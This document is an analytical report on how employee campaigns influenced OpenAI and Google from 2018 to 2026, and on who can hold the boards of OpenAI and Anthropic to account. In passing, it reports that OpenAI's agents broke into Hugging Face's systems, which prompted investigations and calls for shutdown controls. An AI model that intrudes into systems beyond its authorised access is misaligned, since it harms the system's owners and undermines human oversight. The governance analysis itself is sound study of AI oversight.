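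After the three lost their jobs, the 2024 reforms let them publish a letter criticising OpenAI without risking their vested equity, as long as they signed nothing new. Under the old exit papers, publishing it could have cost them that equity.

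## What has staff pressure changed since 2023?

OpenAI dropped its old exit agreements in 2024 after former employees and the press objected. Since then, employees have campaigned over OpenAI's legal structure, its president's political donations, the military use of AI and the speed of AI research. They often got part of what they wanted, but it is harder to tell how much of this was due to them, because regulators, customers or voters were usually pushing for the same things.

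Most of these campaigns involved a small share of employees, who wrote letters, argued with executives or gave money. None resembled November 2023, when almost the whole staff threatened to leave within days. An earlier protest at Google had shown that a minority of employees could sometimes win.

### Google and Project Maven

Belfield (2020) surveyed six years of campaigning by AI researchers and other technology workers in *Activism by the AI Community*. He attributed their successes to a shared culture and to bargaining power, which depends on how much each side would lose if they failed to agree. AI researchers had strong bargaining power because demand for them far exceeded supply. Belfield quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, advising researchers to "vote with their feet".

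Belfield also uses the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit", which means leaving an organisation, and "voice", which means staying and trying to change it. The two are connected, since managers have more reason to listen to someone who could easily work elsewhere. Belfield adds that technology products need constant maintenance, so managers cannot easily wait out a dispute with the people who maintain them. Companies that sell to consumers also have to worry about public opinion.

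His main example is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google's part in it became public in March 2018. In April, about 3,000 employees signed a letter against it, under 4% of the roughly 85,000 at Google's parent company. Several people resigned. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles, and in October it withdrew from bidding for a large Pentagon cloud contract.

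The employees stopped Google's involvement in the programme, but Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). In February 2025, Google removed from its principles a pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

Belfield expected AI workers to keep some influence but thought it might shrink as the issues became less new and more political. He also said that people who favoured military work might become more united than its opponents. Some Google employees were already tired by late 2018. During a protest over a censored search engine for China, two of them wrote that fighting one project at a time was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

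### Former employees and OpenAI's conversion

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would no longer control it and would receive shares instead. On 11 April 2025, twelve former employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Rosie Campbell, submitted a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit as friends of the court, meaning they were not parties to the case.

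The twelve argued that OpenAI would violate its mission if it removed the nonprofit's control. They also said that OpenAI's leaders had told staff this control was essential, and had used it to recruit people who might otherwise have worked elsewhere. If that is right, some employees took jobs partly because of a promise that OpenAI was about to withdraw.

Later that month, ten former employees signed the Not For Private Gain campaign's open letter, along with Nobel laureates, law professors and others. The letter asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the conversion. OpenAI responded in a statement that Fortune printed. It said that the nonprofit would be "strengthened" and that some of these former employees now worked at Anthropic, itself a public benefit corporation. The campaign replied that none of the former OpenAI employees who signed the letter worked there.

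On 5 May, OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control after all. This was the former employees' main request, and it came less than four weeks after their brief. But they had already left, so they could not threaten to resign. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, attributed the decision to discussions with civic leaders and the offices of the two attorneys general.

Taylor's explanation is plausible. Either attorney general could have gone to court to block the conversion, and OpenAI needed to settle its structure to satisfy investors. Musk's lawsuit gave it another reason to choose a plan that was easier to defend. The former employees may have helped by giving two busy state offices a first-hand account of what OpenAI had promised, though no public evidence shows how much weight either office gave it. The attorneys general probably influenced the decision much more than the brief did.

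### The letters on military AI

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI companies to let the military use their models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused unless its contract ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. As the talks broke down, employees of Google and OpenAI published a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to stand together and refuse permission for domestic mass surveillance and for "autonomously killing people without human oversight".

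The letter gained signatures quickly. The Decoder counted nearly 50 signatories from OpenAI and 175 from Google in an early version. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) said the signatures could push both companies to adopt Anthropic's limits. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* counted more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google. WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* gives 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI on 28 February, and Nolan reported a total of nearly 900 by 10 March. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees by then, so the 93 signatories were about 2% of its staff.

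On 27 February, hours after Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon collapsed, Altman announced that OpenAI had reached its own agreement. He said it prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. The Intercept (2026) objected that OpenAI had offered no proof of these terms.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes some of the contract. The original version allowed use for "all lawful purposes" and barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March, OpenAI published additional language that rules out deliberately using its models to spy on Americans at home. The new text also covers personal data the government buys.

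The last addition matters because American agencies can buy location records and browsing histories from data brokers, and the original wording mentioned only private information. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the service. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Altman approached a senior Pentagon official to rework the contract, and as of 3 March the two sides had agreed on the new language but had not formally signed it.

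Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the revised surveillance language a significant improvement but pointed out that it did not address autonomous weapons. The contract bars the military from using OpenAI's models to direct such weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI argues that it makes up for this limit by supplying the models only through the cloud and keeping its own safety systems running. Nolan (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, also reports that some employees wanted independent lawyers to read the whole contract and tell staff what they found.

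Staff pressure probably contributed to the new surveillance terms. Altman admitted in a message to employees that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, wrote publicly that he did not think the deal was worth it. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics, resigned over the deal, though Nolan reported her resignation only after OpenAI had published the new terms.

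But customers were angry too. Claude reached the top of Apple's App Store for the first time, which suggested that people were switching from ChatGPT in protest. Altman spent part of the weekend taking questions from the public on X. Employees, customers and civil liberties critics all complained over the same three days, so it is impossible to tell which of them influenced him.

Google's employees made much the same demand and lost. More than 100 of its AI staff had written separately to Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, asking Google to adopt Anthropic's limits. Dean joined more than 30 Google and OpenAI employees in a court brief supporting Anthropic against the government. In late April, however, news leaked that Google was about to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nearly 600 employees signed a letter in protest, and the total later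 reached about a thousand.

In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Nolan (2026) reports that Google's leaders told staff the company "proudly" works with the military. Google's contract with the military says the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Nolan that this wording did not bind the Pentagon. Bullock reads the contract as also requiring Google to adjust its safety filters if the government asks.

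Google's employees were in a weaker position than in 2018. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had reduced workers' leverage, and that Google had closed the internal social network and many of the mailing lists they had used to organise. A current DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the contract. This made it harder for a protest to spread, as the threshold model would predict.

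Outside pressure had also shifted against the staff. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms in 2026, so Google could say it was following the rest of the industry. After Anthropic refused, the government had punished it by cancelling its contracts and labelling it a "supply-chain risk", which meant military contractors had to stop using its products. If Google's leaders had agreed with their staff, the company could have lost a lot of money.

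### Brockman's political donations

OpenAI employees had more success in a dispute with Greg Brockman over political donations. Leading the Future, a super PAC, said Brockman and his wife, Anna, would give it $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. A super PAC can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future supports candidates who favour the AI industry and has campaigned against some who want stricter regulation.

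Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. It spent about $8.2 million opposing him, and groups favouring AI safeguards spent more than $19 million supporting him. He narrowly lost his primary in June 2026. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, found that the OpenAI employees who donated the most had given hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him.

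At a meeting in May, employees pressed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, to explain the company's relationship with the fund. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that an employee described the meeting as tense. OpenAI published a statement shortly afterwards, on 1 June. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, by then the chief strategy officer, previewed it for employees the same day.

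OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) states that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views." It adds that the Brockmans acted in a personal capacity and that OpenAI neither directed the fund nor had "visibility into their operations". Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, said he was happy with the statement. Shantanu Jain, another technical researcher, was pleased to have something to show congressional staff.

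The statement did not mention that Lehane had advised on setting up the fund, though OpenAI says he has no current involvement. It also left out that Nathan Leamer, who runs a group affiliated with Leading the Future, had told Transformer a month earlier that OpenAI was one of four organisations funding his project. OpenAI and Leading the Future both deny that the company gave any money. Leamer may have been treating Brockman's donation as OpenAI's, which was the confusion that the employees were complaining about.

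About ten days after the statement, Brockman told staff on Slack that he had "no plans to donate more at this time" and felt terrible that the fund had become "so much of a distraction for people here". The public learned of his message only on 30 September, when the New York Times reported it, according to Stan's *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026).

The evidence of staff influence is stronger here than in the other cases because Brockman himself cited the effect on colleagues as a concern. The timing is less clear. The fund had expected his second $25 million by the end of March 2026, but it had not arrived. He may therefore have had doubts by then, well before the May meeting, although some employees may already have been complaining too.

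Brockman also had political reasons to stop supporting Leading the Future. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, reports that the public had turned sharply against AI and data centres, and that any link with the super PAC had become a severe liability for candidates. In September, about a hundred Democratic campaign workers signed a letter urging their party to refuse its money. The letter came too late to explain the decision Brockman announced in June, but it would have given him little reason to reconsider.

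Some employees also funded a campaign on the other side. Fearn (2026) reports in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that seven of them gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports candidates who favour stricter rules for AI companies. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000 of that. The gifts became public in July, after Brockman had told staff he would stop.

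Guardrails Alliance said pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had caused Brockman's reversal, but it had an obvious interest in saying so. The donations alone could not have made much difference to the elections. Guardrails Alliance had raised about $742,000, while Leading the Future had raised $75.8 million by the end of June, including Brockman's first $25 million, which it kept. The donations were more useful as publicity, because they showed that some OpenAI safety researchers disagreed with the company's president strongly enough to give money.

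OpenAI's lobbying changed over the same period. It had supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. After employees expressed disappointment, it withdrew its support and endorsed a much stronger bill, SB 315. It later backed a California bill on independent audits. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that researchers and other employees believe they helped cause this shift. A source close to the Trump administration agreed, complaining that researchers had "neutered" the company.

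An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that internal debate was healthy but that the company's policy positions ultimately came from what it saw in its own technology. Other people close to the AI companies said that once executives thought regulation was coming anyway, they did better to shape it than to resist it. On that view, employees may have made OpenAI change its position a few months earlier than it otherwise would have.

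### Pacing the Frontier

The largest staff statement since 2023 was addressed to the US government. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July, warns that companies may soon automate AI research and that progress could then outpace people's ability to control the systems. It asks the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

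The statement had 1,134 signatories on its first day and later 1,171, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). They worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies. They wanted governments to have the option of a slowdown later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Their reason was that each company is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

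Company leaders also supported the statement, so it should not be treated as staff overruling them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Both companies officially endorsed it. Employees may have persuaded some of these executives beforehand, but the statement is equally consistent with leaders welcoming a request that would bind their competitors as well.

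Some signatories wanted more than their employers had promised. In a comment published with the statement, Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" and said the companies had to coordinate to slow it down. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. More than a thousand people signed publicly, including senior executives, so researchers who privately worry about the pace can see that many colleagues share their concern.

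The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October counted 394 of its employees among the signatories. That is about 9% of a staff of 4,500, and probably a little less by July, since OpenAI was growing quickly. In 2023, 97% of its 770 employees signed the staff letter.

The two percentages measure different things. In 2023, employees thought they had days to save the company, their jobs and the value of their units. Those who did not sign *Pacing the Frontier* lost nothing and may still have agreed with it. OpenAI has also hired many people outside research, who may have felt less qualified to sign. Senior leaders endorsed both letters, which made it fairly safe for junior employees to sign. Since this did not produce near-unanimity in 2026, the immediate danger to OpenAI was probably essential to the near-unanimity in 2023.

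The statement is difficult to connect to any later decision. Yildirim reports that by September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been working together on safety for several weeks. But OpenAI had admitted in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, which gave company leaders a strong reason to cooperate whether or not their employees had signed the statement.

### When did staff get what they wanted?

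The table treats the military dispute as two cases because OpenAI and Google responded differently. Its last column lists other influences on the leaders' decisions.

| Case | Demand | How many joined | Threat | What leaders did | Other influences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, Google, 2018 | End work on drone footage | About 3,000 employees | Several resigned | Did not renew the contract | Wider campaign against autonomous weapons |
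| OpenAI's conversion, 2025 | Keep nonprofit control | Twelve former employees in the brief, ten in the open letter | None | Kept nonprofit control | Two attorneys general; Musk's lawsuit |
| Military use, OpenAI, 2026 | Refuse mass surveillance and autonomous killing | 93 employees by 28 February | None as a group; one senior resignation | Signed a contract, then tightened its surveillance terms | Customers switching to Claude; public criticism |
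| Military use, Google, 2026 | Much the same | About 1,000 employees | None as a group | Signed a contract | Competitors' contracts; the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic |
| Leading the Future, 2026 | Separate OpenAI from the fund | An unknown number in May; seven donors by July | None known | Published a statement; Brockman withheld $25 million | Public hostility to AI and to the fund |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Government tools for pacing AI | 1,171 people, 394 of them at OpenAI | None | Signed and endorsed it | Leaders already agreed |

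The number of employees involved does not predict the result. About a thousand Google employees failed to stop a contract in 2026, while a much smaller group at OpenAI seems to have helped obtain new contract terms within days. Having scarce skills does not guarantee success either. Google DeepMind's researchers, like OpenAI's, are among the most sought-after in the world, but Google's leaders still refused.

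Outside pressure seems to matter more than staff pressure. Where staff got at least part of what they asked for after 2023, outsiders with their own leverage wanted something similar: the attorneys general over the conversion, customers over surveillance, and voters over the political fund. At Google in 2026, the most powerful outsider was the Pentagon, which wanted the opposite of what staff were asking for.

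Another common feature is that leaders had already endorsed the principle behind the demand. OpenAI had told recruits that nonprofit control was essential. Altman had publicly supported Anthropic's two limits before signing a contract that seemed to weaken them. Employees could therefore accuse their leaders of inconsistency, which is easier than persuading them to adopt a new principle. This was harder for Google's employees after the company removed its weapons pledge.

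The concessions were also fairly small. OpenAI kept a contract but added language to it, and it issued a statement about a fund it said it did not control. Brockman saved $25 million. Keeping nonprofit control was a larger concession, but OpenAI made it while under scrutiny from two attorneys general. In these cases, staff alone never made an AI lab give up something its leaders badly wanted.

The unspoken threat that researchers might leave may still have helped. Curi writes that companies competing for top researchers have offered pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told her that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep such people. Executives who believe this may change course before anyone threatens to resign, and outsiders would have little evidence of why. The published letters could therefore understate researchers'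 influence.

Six cases are too few to establish any of this firmly. They are also not a random sample, because journalists are more likely to hear about a public letter or a reversal than about a manager privately refusing an employee. Four of the six at least partly concern OpenAI, and some people appear in more than one case. Wolfe, for example, welcomed the June statement and was also one of the seven donors. The outcomes are open to dispute too, since someone who cared mainly about autonomous weapons would count OpenAI's revised contract as a defeat.

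The comparison between OpenAI and Google is the most informative because employees made nearly the same demand within a few months. But the companies differed in how their customers reacted, what their leaders had promised and what their competitors had already signed. A better test of staff power would be a case where employees wanted something expensive and no regulator, customer or politician supported them. The dismissals of October 2026, which OpenAI has not reversed, are closer to such a case.

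## Who can hold the boards of OpenAI and Anthropic to account now?

Employees can press a lab's directors to change course but cannot replace them. At OpenAI, the nonprofit's board can replace the directors. At Anthropic, a trust chooses most of the directors and the founders choose the rest. Both arrangements are new. OpenAI restructured in October 2025 after negotiating conditions with two attorneys general, and Anthropic created a special voting share for its founders when it sold stock to the public in November 2026.

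### The OpenAI Foundation's control of the company

Fortune (2025) reported that the restructuring turned OpenAI's for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, which the nonprofit still controls. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation and received 26% of the company, replacing its 2% stake and its claim on profits above the caps. Its stake has since fallen to about 22.5%, presumably because the company issued new shares. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, the stake is worth roughly $192 billion. Microsoft owns slightly more, at 23.3%.

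The Foundation controls the company through a separate class of shares, Class N, because its 22.5% stake would not normally be enough. OpenAI's memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General gives the Foundation's board the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors for as long as the Foundation holds these shares. The Foundation's board can also remove directors. The memorandum does not use the word "sole" for removal, so other shareholders might conceivably be able to remove a director too, but only the Foundation could choose the replacement.

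The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, amend its governance guidelines or sell material assets. It needs the same approval to create shares that can vote for directors, with an exception for one existing class. Investors therefore cannot gain control of the board simply by investing more.

The Foundation's directors could give up the Class N shares voluntarily. They would presumably have to notify California's attorney general first, because the memorandum requires 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or to losing its sole right of appointment. The attorney general has no veto, but could use the 21 days to demand information, hire experts at the Foundation's expense and prepare to go to court.

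The nonprofit has lost its power to decide when OpenAI has reached AGI for the purposes of Microsoft's licence. The October 2025 deal with Microsoft gave that decision to an independent panel, and the two companies dropped the AGI clause in April 2026.

### The safety committee

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee reviews how OpenAI develops and releases its models. It can order the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. The memorandum requires a contract between the company and the Foundation that gives the committee an effective right of approval over safety matters. OpenAI must send this contract to California's attorney general but does not have to publish it.

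The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He sits on the Foundation's board but cannot join the company's. He can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees as an observer, and he must receive whatever the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are sent about safety.

The company's directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. The memorandum does not explain how to separate a safety question from a commercial one, and a dismissal like Altman's would be hard to classify. Several of the incidents that Tasha McCauley confirmed under oath involved safety reviews, so directors who acted on them today could argue that they had to ignore investors' losses. Their opponents could reply that the dismissal was about a manager's honesty, and that shareholders' interests therefore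 counted. The safety committee could not settle the dispute alone, because the memorandum gives it power over models and safety practices but not over the chief executive's job.

### What the attorneys general can enforce

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review of OpenAI's plans in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine them. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments OpenAI made in return for a "Statement of No Objection". Most of these commitments match California's. The document also describes the attorney general as the legal representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

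Under California's memorandum, senior people from the company must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. The company must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least annually, which goes well beyond Delaware's rules for public benefit corporations.

The memorandum has no expiry date, and neither side can end it alone. The San Francisco Superior Court would hear any dispute. The terms apply only to OpenAI and the attorney general, so an employee, customer or campaign group that believes OpenAI has broken them cannot sue under the memorandum, but can complain to the attorney general's office.

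Neither office would necessarily hear in advance if the board dismissed another chief executive. California's 21-day rule covers a change of control, a change of mission, a reduction in the Foundation's rights and a move of headquarters out of the state, but not the replacement of the chief executive. Delaware's office must have advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which would probably include a new method of choosing directors but might not include a new chief executive. Both offices could still question the directors afterwards, and they now know OpenAI far better than they did in November 2023.

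Some of the conditions rely on OpenAI to supervise itself. For example, a majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who counts as independent. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on putting the mission before private interests. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training.

### Nine directors on both boards

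The memorandum gave the Foundation a year to have at least one director besides Kolter who did not also serve on the company's board. On 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center. Christiano had been one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

*OpenAI Report Card*, a website on which critics graded OpenAI a year after the restructuring, counts eleven directors on the Foundation's board. Nine of them, including Altman, also sit on the company's board, while Christiano and Kolter serve only on the Foundation's. Two of the nine, the finance executives David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July 2026.

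California's wording is slightly odd because it calls for "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board, and Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed the text. Delaware asked only for two directors who do not sit on the company's board, which the Foundation now has. Even the critics accept that Christiano's appointment met California's requirement, so the wording probably makes no practical difference.

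The overlap weakens the Foundation's right to remove the company's directors, because most of the people voting would be deciding whether to remove themselves. It also gives nine people two sets of duties, which can conflict on anything except safety and security.

Having directors sit on both boards does keep the Foundation better informed, though. The 2023 board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and a Foundation board made up entirely of outsiders could end up just as badly informed. Directors who attend the company's meetings will at least know what it is doing. The memorandum avoids this problem for Kolter by letting him observe the meetings and see the papers. The same terms could apply to more directors, but the memorandum does not extend them to Christiano.

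Christiano and Kolter could still be decisive if the other directors disagreed. Suppose the company's board consists of the nine directors who serve on both boards, and they vote five to four to dismiss the chief executive. A majority on the Foundation's board is six votes, so the four who lost would need both Christiano and Kolter to remove the other five from the company's board, while the five would need only one of them to prevent it. If six or more of the nine agreed, Christiano and Kolter could only object. This example assumes that Altman would not have to abstain from a vote about his own job.

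The Foundation's directors elect and remove one another under a 2016 rule that the memorandum does not change. The only outsider with a formal say in who the directors are is Delaware's attorney general, who would have to bring a court case.

### The critics' report card and OpenAI's position

*OpenAI Report Card* is an advocacy document, and its authors had already told California's attorney general in May 2026 that the structure lacked "sufficient safeguards to preserve independent oversight". It concludes that OpenAI met the memorandum's minimum requirements on nonprofit control but not the memorandum's intent.

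Their most serious evidence concerns conflicts of interest. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held personal stakes. OpenAI was also negotiating to buy power from Helion Energy, a fusion company in which Altman's stake was worth about $1.7 billion. Altman's holdings in companies that do business with OpenAI totaled more than $2 billion. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner.

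Much of this evidence comes from filings in Elon Musk's lawsuit, so it has better support than the critics' opinions about motives. It does not prove that OpenAI paid too much or that the directors with stakes took part in the decisions. The memorandum requires conflict-of-interest policies but does not forbid such deals. Still, it is harder to be confident that the board is independent of its chief executive when directors have investments in the company's suppliers.

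The critics' complaints about safety are more mixed. They object that OpenAI removed "safety" from its mission statement, but the memorandum defines the mission by the Foundation's certificate of incorporation, so new wording elsewhere would not change the directors' legal duties. The critics also count four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved over roughly two years, and they relay doubts from the campaign group Not For Private Gain about whether a few part-time directors can do the safety committee's work. Those doubts are reasonable, because a committee that can halt a release still needs staff who can tell it when to.

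In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations". It was responding to a petition against its restructuring plans, well before the memorandum existed, so the letter does not address the critics' later complaints. Jennings also defended the final structure, which she said "requires primacy for safety and security". After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI wrote to California's governor to ask for a stronger SB 53, with shutdown controls and independent audits. The critics reply that OpenAI's own reforms are still voluntary.

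According to the critics, several public bodies are examining OpenAI. California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face incident, and a House committee is looking into Altman's business interests. Ten state attorneys general have asked the SEC to scrutinise those interests before OpenAI sells shares. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents about safety from both OpenAI and Anthropic. These bodies can't choose OpenAI's directors, but they can compel or press the company to hand over evidence that its employees have no right to see.

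### How Anthropic's trust chooses directors

Anthropic has no controlling charity. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust influences the company by choosing directors, in the following steps:

1. The trustees choose one another. The trust has five places, which the existing trustees fill by majority vote after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. Terms last one year, and trustees can renew them without limit.
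2. The trust holds a single Class T share, which carries no right to profits.
3. With that share, the trustees elect four of Anthropic's seven directors and can remove them.
4. The seven directors appoint and supervise the chief executive.

These details come mainly from *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that draws on the final prospectus and lists a bot as co-author. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms that the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board.

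The trustees' share of the board grew gradually. Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust into its investment documents in 2021 and created the Class T shares in 2023. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan for the trust to choose one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic promised at the time that the trust would elect a majority within four years. The trust gained the right to fill four of seven seats in February 2026, according to Zinner. One of the four requires additional approval, so the trustees may not be entirely free to fill it.

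Anthropic's trust had the right to a majority on the board but did not have one on 7 October. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous forum writer, lists the directors on that date. The trust's directors were Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Shareholders had elected the other three directors, who included Dario and Daniela Amodei. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive could break a tie, so Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote in a three-three split. Because Narasimhan joined only in April and Kreps left in May, the trust's directors had a working majority for about a month at most before October. The trustees could have restored it at any time by filling the empty seat.

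Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that four of the five trustee places were filled in late October. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. None of them is known mainly for work on AI safety, although Anthropic's 2023 plan listed it first among the kinds of expertise trustees should have. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

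The trustees hold no equity in Anthropic, as the company noted when it announced Bernanke's appointment (Anthropic, 2026), so they have no financial reason to favour investors. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, the prospectus expressly denies them any power over daily management or strategy. Trustees who wanted to stop a dangerous release would have to persuade the directors, or replace those the trustees had chosen.

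### What the prospectus added

Anthropic filed a public prospectus on 26 October 2026 and began trading on Nasdaq in November at $83 a share. OpenAI confirmed in June that it had filed for a share sale, but it has not published a prospectus, and Altman said in September that the sale would wait until 2027.

The prospectus revealed a second centre of power at Anthropic. Its seven co-founders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, jointly own a company that holds one Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no right to profits. Holders of ordinary Class A shares split the other 49.9%, however many of those shares exist. Anthropic warned buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" on which shareholders vote.

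The founders' share lets them choose the three directors whom the trust does not. The trust elects the other four but has no vote on general shareholder business. Those four could outvote the other three and dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, but they could not remove him from the board. In 2023, by contrast, four of OpenAI's directors removed Altman as chief executive and from the board at once.

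Anthropic justified the arrangement by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a repost of a Reuters report. Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and without the special share, doing so would reduce their votes. But the arrangement protects the founders' judgement as well as the mission, so shareholders who thought the founders had betrayed it could not outvote them.

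Lichtenberg describes two limits on this power. If a majority of the founders cannot agree how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. The share also disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at the company for 90 days, and Class A shareholders would then elect the three directors. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust should become more important in the long run.

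Anthropic's largest business partners have money at stake but few votes. Amazon held 14.6% of the stock after the sale and Google 13.4%, mostly or entirely in non-voting shares. These shares are called Class N, the same name OpenAI uses for the shares that carry all the power over its board. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought $26 billion of Anthropic's non-voting stock alongside the public sale. Zinner points out that suppliers have contracts covering when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. There is no sign that a supplier has used these terms to pressure the board, but Microsoft influenced OpenAI in 2023 without needing a vote.

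### Who can change or end the trust

In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic described "failsafe" provisions that would let a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders change the trust or its powers over the trustees' objections. The required majority would rise as the trust gained seats. However, Anthropic expected most changes to come from agreement between the trustees and either the board or the other shareholders.

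Anthropic did not give the percentages. When loops examined the company's charter in early October, the only relevant provision allowed the trust's share to be converted into ordinary stock, and only with the trust's consent. The post concludes that the override must be in the separate trust agreement, which was not public.

The share sale seems to have changed who would exercise that override. The prospectus created a fifth class of stock, Class E, for employees other than the co-founders. These shares have no economic value and carry votes only on "certain limited matters". A month earlier, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described the plan as giving employees a tie-breaking vote on some corporate issues. According to Popular AI, employees can use the shares to vote on specified protections. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus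 as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

If that reading is correct, Anthropic has created a legal version of what happened at OpenAI in 2023, when Altman and nearly all the staff overcame a mission-bound board without any right to do so. Anthropic's founders, who include its chief executive, could use a formal procedure in a dispute with the trust if they won the employees' support. Employees could also block the founders by withholding that support, which would make Class E a real check on the founders. The strength of that check would depend on how many employees had to agree and how freely they could vote against their bosses.

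### What the trust has to publish

The trust has very few duties to inform the public. According to loops, it did not have to make public filings about its trust agreement as of 7 October. Another contract, a "Voting Agreement" that may affect which directors the trust appoints, was also private. The post called on Anthropic to publish both and expected that the share sale might lead to their release.

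Anthropic must tell the trustees in advance about certain major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares. This gives them time to act through their directors, but the trustees do not have to tell anyone else what they learned or how they responded.

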